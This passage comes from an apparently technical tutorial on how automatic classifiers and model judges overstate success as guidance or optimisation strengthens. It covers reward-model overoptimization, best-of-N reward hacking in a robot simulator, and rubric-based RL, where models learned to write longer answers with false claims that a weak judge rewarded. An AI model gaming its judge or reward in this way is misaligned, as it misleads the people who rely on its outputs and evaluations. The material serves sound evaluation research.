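The study also redrew the judge's error rates in each of its 10,000 rounds. Holding them fixed would treat the estimates from the labels as exact and make the interval much too narrow. In the running example, the standard error of the adjusted count would shrink from about 8 points to about 1.

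### The difference between two systems

The safest way to compare two systems is to label a random sample from each, estimate each success rate from its own labels, and subtract. With 200 labels per system and a standard error of 3.0 points for each, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{3.0^2 + 3.0^2}$, or 4.2 points. The 95% margin is about ±8 points, which is too wide to tell most similar systems apart. If both systems answered the same prompts, the evaluator should resample prompts in the bootstrap and keep each pair of answers together, which usually narrows the interval. The evaluator can test in the same way whether the gap changes from one guidance strength to another.

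Reusing the classifier's error rates from one system for the other saves labels, but it can give a wrong estimate. If the evaluator had measured the error rates before steering, on the 200 outputs of the first section, they might have found a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Applying these to the steered replies would give an adjusted success rate of (0.92 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 103%. The evaluator could at least detect the mistake in this case, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

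Fiedler compared the answers of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Counting passes | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
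| Adjusted count, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Adjusted count, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the adjusted count with shared error rates gave the wrong winner by 33 points, and its interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. It did worse than making no correction. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but left the interval too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but overestimated the difference, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

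Fiedler recommends checking TPR − FPR for each system before trusting any corrected comparison. In biology, it was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A low value is reason to doubt every estimate for that system, and if the values for two systems differ clearly, the same error rates can't be used for both. The customer-reply classifier's value is 0.25, between those for Qwen and Gemma.

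Sharing error rates between two models can mislead even when they pass the check. In mathematics the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, but sharing error rates still produced a confident verdict for Qwen when the two models were practically equal. An evaluator who needs to separate two systems this close has to label outputs from both, which can take thousands of labels according to the formula in the previous section.

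## How the gap changes as guidance gets stronger

The gap can be much larger at one guidance strength than at another, even with the same classifier and raters. Stronger guidance puts outputs in score ranges that were nearly empty before, where the classifier may be least accurate. An evaluator therefore needs to know the classifier's error in each score range and have labels for outputs at several guidance strengths.

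### Calibration in each score range

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier's probabilities match the true success rate at different scores. The evaluator sorts labelled outputs into score ranges, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of successes in each range against the average predicted probability. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the classifier overpredicts success in that range.

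Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in range $b$, $\bar{s}_b$ is their average predicted probability, and $\bar{y}_b$ is their true success rate. The average weights each range by its share of the outputs, so a range with few outputs has little effect on the average.

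Suppose that 98% of validation outputs fall in score ranges where the error is 0.01, and the top-scoring 2% fall in a range where it is 0.25. The ECE is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.25, or about 0.015, which looks good. If guidance then puts 90% of outputs in the top range, the ECE becomes 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.25, or about 0.23. The ECE rises because more outputs fall where the error is large, even though the classifier is no worse at any score. This assumes that the error in the top range stays at 0.25, but guidance can also increase it, for the reasons given earlier.

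A random validation sample has few labels for the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most. Of 1,000 labelled outputs, only 20 would be in the top 2% by score. If their average score is 0.95 and 14 succeed, the measured gap is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±20. Labelling 200 outputs from that range would reduce the margin to about ±6.

Ranges with few labels also inflate the ECE, because the absolute value counts chance differences in either direction as error. In a range with 20 labels and a true success rate of 90%, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an error of about 5 points on average. The absolute value also doesn't show whether the classifier predicts too much success or too little, so the evaluator should also report the signed difference for each range.

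### A sweep over five strengths

In a sweep, the evaluator measures the predicted and true success rates at several guidance strengths, ideally with unguided outputs as a baseline. The evaluator generates outputs from the same prompts at each strength, runs the classifier on all of them, and has raters label a random sample from each strength. Raters should see the samples mixed together, so that a change in their standards over time isn't mistaken for an effect of guidance.

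The generator of customer replies has these rates at its five strengths:

| Strength | Pass rate | True success rate | Gap | Lowest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 11% |
| 2 | 75% | 66% | 9 points | 26% |
| 3 | 85% | 72% | 13 points | 46% |
| 4 | 92% | 72% | 20 points | 71% |
| 5 | 97% | 61% | 36 points | 92% |

The last column divides the gap by the share of bad replies, as in the earlier calculation for strength 4. At strength 5, the classifier passes at least 36 of every 39 bad replies, so it barely distinguishes good replies from bad ones.

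Up to strength 3, the pass rate rises by 25 points and the true success rate by 17, so guidance improves the outputs, but by less than the pass rate indicates. Between strengths 3 and 4, the pass rate rises by another 7 points while the true rate stays flat. At strength 5, the pass rate is at its highest and the true rate has dropped by 11 points. A developer who saw only the pass rates would choose strength 5, which is worse than strength 2.

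The gap widens at every step, even where guidance helps, so a widening gap doesn't prove that guidance has gone too far; only the true success rate can show that. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N sampling can't cause a systematic decline if the scoring model overstates every output's quality by the same amount, because the ranking is still correct.

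#### What 200 labels per strength can show

With 200 labels at each strength, each estimate of the true rate has a 95% margin of error of 6 to 7 points, and the difference between two strengths has a margin of about 9. Even if the estimates matched the true rates exactly, only the rise from 55% to 66% and the fall from 72% to 61% would exceed that margin. The rise from 66% to 72% would fall within it, and the evaluator could not rule out a rise or fall of almost nine points between strengths 3 and 4, where the rate is flat. The evaluator could therefore tell that strength 5 is worse than strength 4, but not whether the best strength is 2, 3 or 4.

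Even if the true success rate falls 11 points, from 72% to 61%, about one in three sweeps with 200 labels per strength will show no statistically significant difference. Detecting the 6-point rise between strengths 2 and 3 with 80% probability would take about 930 labels at each strength, by the formula given earlier. With 200 labels per strength, using the same prompts throughout shrinks the margin of error on a difference from 9 points to about 6.5, if successes at different strengths have a correlation of 0.5.

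The gaps have similar margins of error, so the 5-point gap at strength 1 could be zero. From strength 1 to strength 4, the gap changes by no more than the margin of error between neighbouring strengths, but its overall growth from 5 to 20 points is clear, as is the jump to 36 points at strength 5.

### Toxic language: a gap in the opposite direction

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings as they made a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. The automatic scores came from Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, which gives the probability that a text is toxic.

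They tested three methods, alone and in combination. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of them. The second filtered the outputs. It generated up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the one with the lowest score. The third was PPLM, the gradient method mentioned earlier.

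The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt had a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

For the human ratings, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 samples per setting. High scores were rare after detoxification, so they oversampled them, taking 35% of the samples from each of the two lowest quarters of the score range and 15% from each of the two highest. They then weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. At least three of 49 raters judged each sample. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.49 for the original model and 0.48 over all models. The instructions left some cases open, such as sarcasm and neutral reports of violence.

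Methods that lowered the average Perspective score also lowered the average toxicity that human raters reported. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores predicted, and the difference grew as detoxification became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these continuations were false positives.

The classifier overpredicted toxicity on those continuations, and since success here means a harmless text, it underpredicted success. This is the opposite of the error on the customer replies. For example, a toxicity score of 0.8 means a predicted success rate of 20%, but if people find only 40% of such texts toxic, the true success rate is 60%.

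False alarms can come to make up most of the flagged texts even if the classifier's error rates don't change. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. When 10% of texts are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts are toxic. When detoxification has reduced the toxic share to 0.5%, only 31% are. The kind of text also changed in the study. Among continuations with scores above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" was 4.1% for the original model and 30.2% after the strictest training-data filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

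The strongest guidance setting has the least evidence. Each setting should have 45 continuations in the top score range (15% of 300 samples), but the strongest had only 3 across all three methods combined. The trend across the other settings therefore supports the finding better than the result at the strongest setting does.

#### What the toxicity scores missed

Detoxification also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups of people. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions of a text are worse. The original model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering the training data raised it more for the sentences about female actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, and its loss increased the most.

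Perspective gave scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of a set of tweets in African-American English, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Filtering by these scores raised the model's loss more on the tweets in African-American English, which the model already predicted less well.

The classifier's scores for the outputs also differed by dialect, but human raters found no clear difference. When tweets prompted the filtered model, at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 22% of the African-American tweets and 14% of the others. Human raters judged 100 samples per model and dialect and gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within chance. A steering method that uses a classifier with this kind of bias can reduce measured toxicity partly by avoiding harmless language.

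Later experiments, with scores that stand for quality instead of harm, have mostly found that the score overstates success as guidance gets stronger.

### Images: comparing methods at the same strength

*Guidance Matters* (2026) examines models that predict which of two images people would prefer. Researchers use these preference models to compare ways of guiding image generators. The usual way, classifier-free guidance, needs no classifier. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from the unfinished image twice, with the text prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{cond}}$) and without it ($\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$), then exaggerates the difference:

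$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

High values of the guidance scale $\omega$, which sets the guidance strength, tend to give oversaturated colours and visible flaws. For the prompt of an astronaut riding a horse, the score from the preference model HPS v2 rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the images began to deteriorate. Three of the five measures tested rose with the scale in this way, all except PickScore and a predictor of aesthetic quality that ignores the prompt.

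This matters when comparing methods because a new guidance method may simply apply ordinary guidance more strongly. To check this, *Guidance Matters* splits each method's step into a part along the ordinary guidance direction and a part at right angles to it. The length of the first part gives the method's effective scale. The study then compares the method with ordinary guidance at the default scale of 5.5 and at the effective scale.

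The table gives win rates on a set of 3,200 prompts, as judged by HPS v2 and averaged over all five measures.

| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2: default | HPS v2: matched | Average: default | Average: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |

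Z-Sampling, CFG++ and SAG are published methods, while the study designed TDG to get high scores without improving the images. Judged by HPS v2, TDG beats ordinary guidance two times in three at the default scale but loses slightly more often than it wins at the matched scale. Z-Sampling keeps a clear advantage after matching, so guidance strength explains only part of its score.

These preference models are held-out scorers, since none of them guided the images. Strong guidance still raised their scores because it produces vivid colours and a close match to the prompt, which these models score highly. In a separate test, the study changed only the colour saturation of 20 real photographs, and HPS v2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them.

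The study has no human ratings, so it can't measure a calibration gap. It shows that a higher guidance scale raises the scores, but some of the increase may reflect human preference, because people also tend to like saturated colours. A method called APG, designed to reduce oversaturation, wins only 18% of comparisons scored by HPS v2. The next step is to test whether people would rate it higher.

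The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, gives partial support. Lower is better. On 30,000 captions, the distance worsened from 13.56 at a scale of 5.5 to 16.07 at 8.99, while HPS v2 rose from 28.73 to 29.28. But the distance fell to 14.21 at a scale of 10.81, so it did not worsen steadily as the scale increased.

### Curves of proxy and gold scores

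The standard way to plot a sweep comes from research on reward models. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* plotted two scores against guidance strength: a "proxy" score from the model that guides the outputs and a "gold" score that represents the truth. The gold score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because human labels at every strength would have cost too much. That model also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train and test proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

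The proxy score kept rising with strength, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain over unguided outputs, and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from them. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

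The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. But $d$ grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.9 at 100 to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. If the gold score peaked at 100 candidates, the formula would still give 92% of the peak gain at 1,000, and the gain would not return to zero until about 5 million. A best-of-N experiment with a few hundred candidates may therefore show a plateau even if the gold score would decline under a stronger search.

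Larger proxy models and more training data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the position of the peak must also depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so a safe guidance strength found for one classifier can't be carried over to another trained on less data.

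Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, and moved much further from the original generator for the same gain, so a given value of $d$ doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. That plot is a useful alternative for a sweep that compares ways of steering.

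#### Other possible shapes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality may change as guidance gets stronger: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper gives a theorem that for best-of-N and similar methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as strength increases. An evaluator would then be able to find the best strength easily by stopping once quality began to fall.

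The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the success rate is 50% for outputs in the bottom half by score, 100% between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 0% between the 90th and 99.9th, and 100% in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then succeeds 65% of the time with one candidate, 69% with two, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds if the success rate has at most one turning point as the score increases. A reliability diagram can suggest whether this is true, if it has enough labels for the highest-scoring outputs.

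### Best-of-N with a robot's simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports actual success at several strengths. A policy for a robot arm proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a simulator scored each for safety and progress. The simulated arm then carried out the highest-scoring movement. The researchers added three kinds of error to the scoring simulator, but not to the one that carried out the movements: noise in object positions, an arm that responded too strongly, and an arm that responded too weakly. They ran 60 tasks ten times at each setting.

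| Scoring simulator | Candidates | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors, average of three kinds | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Without errors | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across all tasks, even a faulty scorer did no visible harm. The 3-point improvement has a margin of error of about ±5 points if the episodes are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance.

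The declines that give the paper its title come from groups of tasks that Khattar and colleagues selected because they show the effect. In one group, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the 12-point drop has a margin of error of about ±17 points. In a soda-can handover task, completion fell from 5 of 10 episodes to 1 of 10, and the 90% intervals, 27 to 73% and 2 to 35%, overlap. Choosing the most striking of 60 cases also makes chance declines look real, by the same mechanism as the optimizer's curse.

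Counting false passes gives stronger evidence. For decisions where they had saved all 75 candidates, Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that considers only movements the noisy simulator predicts to be safe. The rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it searched the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when it searched all 75. Both searches used the same states and the same saved candidates, so the increase comes from the wider search.

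A softer selection rule, which usually picks a high-scoring movement but not always the highest, gave slightly better results. When the scoring simulator's arm responded too strongly, safe completion was 52.2% with a moderately soft rule and 47.8% with the strict one. This is consistent with performance peaking at intermediate guidance strength, but the difference has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and the softer rule's figure is the best of four settings.

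### Reinforcement learning against a model judge

The clearest recent declines come from reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself. Many developers now train language models on rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer to a particular question should meet. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, the model answered questions from a different source, and both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to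 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44.

The decline occurred at three model sizes and in both subjects:

| Model size | Subject | Stronger judge: peak | Stronger judge: steps 400–600 | Gap between judges: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 46.9 points |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.0 points |
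| 8 billion | Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| 4 billion | Science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.6 points |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.1 points |

Each peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so it is probably slightly too high by chance. That could explain part of the largest model's 3-point decline in medicine, but hardly the declines of 16 to 22 points in science. Adding the gap back to the stronger judge's scores gives the training judge's scores, which in medicine are 68.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 70.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model. After this much training, the training judge scores the smaller model slightly higher, while the stronger judge scores it 5 points lower.

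The stronger judge is also a model, and Yang and colleagues don't treat the size of the gap as meaningful. They rely instead on the two scores moving in opposite directions, since a constant bias in a judge would raise or lower its whole curve without changing its shape. However, the stronger judge could still score answers more harshly as their style changes. Human ratings at a few points along the curve would show whether it does, but the study doesn't report any.

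#### Whether a better judge prevents the decline

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the judge had started marking as met since the last check and counted how many of these a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

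With the weak judge, the rejected share (the portion of newly rewarded content that the panel found missing) rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each configuration was trained only once, so the peak could fall at a different step in another run.

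The judge made the same kinds of mistakes throughout training. About a third involved a criterion with several parts, where the answer met only some of them. Training made mistakes more frequent but didn't change the proportion of each kind, which suggests that an evaluator could find the judge's weak points by labelling outputs from early in training.

A better judge did not correct the mismatch between the criterion and what people want. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model. Using the rubrics, the panel of three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower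 for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. A sweep scored only by the rubrics would have shown steady improvement, with a small gap between the training judge and the panel.

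## When generation follows the classifier's gradient

Gradient guidance uses the slope of the classifier's score, meaning how the predicted probability would change if the unfinished output changed slightly, while best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning use only the score for a finished output. A classifier can give almost perfect probabilities and still have the wrong slope, so good calibration on finished outputs is weak evidence that gradient guidance will work.

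### The guidance equation

Let $x$ be an output and $y$ the requested attribute. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of outputs that have the attribute:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to $x$ then removes $p(y)$, which doesn't depend on $x$:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

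A diffusion model learns the term $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ in training. It is the direction that makes an unfinished image look more like an ordinary one. (Researchers call this gradient the "score", which has nothing to do with a classifier's score.) The classifier supplies $\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$, the direction that most raises the log-probability of the attribute. The sampler adds the two at every step, and developers usually multiply the classifier's term by a weight $\lambda$:

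$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \lambda\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

At any noise level, this is the gradient of a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^\lambda$. Suppose two images are equally common and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The first image is then 1.5 times as likely as the second under this distribution with $\lambda = 1$, and 7.6 times as likely with $\lambda = 5$. If people would accept both images equally often, the higher weight turns a modest error into a strong and useless preference. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, note that practitioners typically set the weight above 1 because this makes images more convincing, though less varied.

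For a classifier that turns a raw score $z$ into a probability $s$ with the logistic function, the classifier's term has a simple form:

$$\nabla_x \log s = (1 - s)\,\nabla_x z$$

The gradient towards the attribute therefore shrinks as the classifier's predicted probability rises. At a probability of 0.5 it is half the gradient of the raw score, and at 0.99 it is a hundredth.

### Nearly equal probabilities, opposite gradients

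Suppose the unfinished output is a single number $x$ between −2 and 2, and the true probability of success is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Classifier A gives exactly this probability. Classifier B multiplies it by $1 + 0.01\sin(100x)$, which adds a fine ripple. The two never differ by more than one percentage point, but their gradients differ widely:

| $x$ | Probability, A | Probability, B | Gradient of log-probability, A | Gradient of log-probability, B |
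|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| 0.016 | 0.504 | 0.509 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.031 | 0.508 | 0.508 | +0.49 | −0.51 |

The ripple is only 1% high, but it repeats so quickly that its slope is larger than the true curve's. At $x = 0.031$ the classifiers agree on the probability, but B's gradient points the wrong way. Around $x = 0$, B's gradient is wrong in this way at about a third of positions. A reliability diagram would look the same for both classifiers, and best-of-N sampling would work almost equally well with either.

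How much harm this does depends on the procedure. One that climbs B's probability in tiny, noiseless steps from $x = 0$ gets stuck at about $x = 0.021$, on top of the first ripple, where the true probability of success is still only 50.5%. A diffusion sampler adds random noise at each step and passes over many ripples, which push it left about as often as right, so most of the error cancels. Errors do lasting harm to a sampler only if they keep pushing it in the same direction.

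Sahu and colleagues use this kind of ripple to prove that low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee accurate guidance. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct label. In a simulation with 50-dimensional data, they increased the ripples' frequency while reducing their height. As the frequency rose from 10 to 1,000, the gap between the cross-entropy and its lowest possible value fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002. The guidance error, the average squared difference between the classifier's gradient and the true one, stayed at about 0.34. When the ripples' height shrank more slowly, the cross-entropy gap still fell, but the guidance error grew from about 4 to about 300.

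#### When low cross-entropy is enough

The proof has a positive counterpart for smooth classifiers. In a diffusion model, noise blurs the data, so the true probabilities can't have arbitrarily steep slopes or sharp bends. If the classifier obeys similar limits, Sahu and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors,

$$\text{guidance error} \le C\,\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2\,P(y)}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the excess cross-entropy, $d$ the number of dimensions, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the added noise, $P(y)$ the share of the data with the attribute, and $C$ a constant. The error depends on $\varepsilon$, not on $\varepsilon^2$, so a guarantee ten times as strong requires an excess cross-entropy a hundred times lower. Sahu and colleagues construct an example in which the error really does shrink this slowly, so no better general rate exists. The bound is also looser for rare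 attributes and for nearly finished images, which have little noise left.

A high guidance weight $\lambda$ loosens the guarantee much further. The guidance term in the bound on the final outputs' error grows in proportion to $\lambda^2/P(y)^\lambda$. For an attribute found in 10% of the data ($P(y) = 0.1$), raising the weight from 1 to 3 makes that term 900 times larger. The bound is an upper limit, so actual errors may grow far less.

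The theorem gives developers a property to aim for, but it doesn't certify existing classifiers. It assumes bounded data, which holds for pixel values, and limits on the classifier's slopes. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet these limits. The theorem also concerns continuous data, so it doesn't apply directly to text.

Their test on images of handwritten digits is closer to practice. They trained two networks with the same layers but different activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal values. One network used smooth curves and the other used ones with sharp corners. The two had nearly the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy (0.4013 and 0.4018). But the smooth network had smaller gradients, and a held-out classifier recognised more of the digits generated with the smooth network's guidance. The test covered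 only one pair of networks and one simple dataset, and the difference may have causes other than smoothness, since changing the activation functions has other effects too. Still, it shows that two classifiers with nearly the same test results can differ in how well they guide generation.

### Overconfidence on partly denoised images

A classifier's gradient can point in the right direction but be too weak to guide generation. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) examines classifiers that become nearly certain of an image's class while the image still lacks detail. The factor $1 - s$ then almost eliminates the gradient, so the remaining steps proceed much as if unguided. In the paper's experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the most confident quarter of samples had near-perfect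 confidence for most of the generation process.

Unfamiliar input is part of the cause. Some of the classifiers had never been trained on noisy images, so at each step the sampler predicts the finished image from the noisy one and gives that prediction to the classifier. Checking calibration only on finished images would miss any error at this stage.

Rescaling an overconfident classifier can help here, although it makes no difference to best-of-N sampling. Suppose the raw score is 6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9975. Guidance multiplies the raw score's gradient by one minus the probability, or about 0.0025. Dividing all raw scores by 3 lowers the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The multiplier becomes 0.12 / 3, or about 0.04, which makes the guidance 16 times stronger. Rescaling changes only the gradient's length, so it can't correct a gradient that points the wrong way.

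#### Calibration by fine-tuning

Javid and colleagues first fine-tuned a classifier with an extra loss intended to improve calibration. For each training image, it measures the distance between the classifier's confidence $\hat p$ and the result $a$, which is 1 if the predicted class is correct and 0 if not:

$$\sqrt{(\hat p - a)^2 + \beta}$$

The small constant $\beta$ only smooths the curve near zero. With the fine-tuned classifier, the Fréchet inception distance improved from 6.15 to 5.94, averaged over three runs.

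Better calibration may not have caused the improvement, because calibrated confidence doesn't minimize this loss. Suppose the classifier labels 70% of a group of similar images correctly. At confidence $\hat p$, the average loss is about $0.7(1 - \hat p) + 0.3\hat p$, or $0.7 - 0.4\hat p$, which is lowest at 100% confidence. Expected calibration error avoids this problem by averaging the results within each score range before comparing them with the confidence. Javid and colleagues add their loss to the ordinary cross-entropy at equal weight, which reduces the effect. With two classes, the combined loss would be lowest at about 77% confidence, still above the correct 70%.

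#### Corrections during sampling

The other remedies leave the classifier unchanged and alter the gradient during sampling. One adds the entropy of the classifier's probabilities to the quantity that guidance maximises, which discourages certainty about any class. Another weights each image in a batch according to the classifier's probability for it. The most successful remedies penalise the distance between the classifier's probabilities and a softened target, which gives the requested class about 10% and divides the rest equally among the other classes.

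One version of this penalty uses reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Its correction raises the raw score of the requested class while the class's probability is below about 10%, and lowers the score once the probability is higher. Later in the process, the correction therefore opposes overconfidence instead of adding to the push towards the class.

| Change | Images generated | Distance before | Distance after |
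|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 10,000 | 6.15 | 5.94 |
| Batch weighting | 10,000 | 5.34 | 5.28 |
| Entropy term | 10,000 | 5.34 | 5.30 |
| Softened target, reverse KL | 10,000 | 5.34 | 5.12 |
| Softened target, Jensen-Shannon, smaller classifier | 50,000 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Softened target, Jensen-Shannon, larger classifier | 50,000 | 2.19 | 2.13 |

The distance depends on the number of images, so only figures within a row are comparable. The improvements range from 1% to 4%. Using the larger classifier lowered the distance more (from 2.37 to 2.19) than any correction did at that sample size.

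None of these figures is a success rate. The Fréchet inception distance describes a whole collection of images, so it can improve because the images are more varied or realistic, even if no more of them show the requested class. Javid and colleagues also report precision and recall, but in image generation these measure realism and variety, not whether the images match the request. The study therefore supports using calibration-based corrections to improve image collections slightly, but it doesn't show whether they narrow the calibration gap.

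### Gradients in text generation

Words can't change by small amounts, so gradient methods for text adjust the language model's internal activations instead. PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues published in 2020, was an early and influential example. Before each token, it computes how the activations would have to change to raise an attribute classifier's probability, shifts them slightly in that direction, and samples the token from the resulting distribution. Additional terms keep the text close to what the original model would write. The language model doesn't need retraining, which made the method easy to apply to new attributes.

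PPLM's measured success has varied with the task and the evaluator. When it controlled only sentiment, as reported earlier, an external classifier put its success rate about 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing, which was lower than its own classifier indicated. PPLM did worse when it controlled four attributes of a restaurant review at once. Bing and Shao quote a 2024 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues in which it scored 42.5% on one test and 40.6% on another, both about chance level. For sentiment alone, it scored 50.0%, which is also chance level.

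Following the gradient can't fully explain the chance-level scores, because Yang and Klein's next-token reweighting uses no gradient and scored 41.7% and 40.4% in the same benchmark. The other seven methods scored between 52% and 69%. Both methods that scored at chance add a classifier to an already trained language model, and this approach was too weak to control four attributes together in this benchmark.

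### A code that satisfied its classifiers

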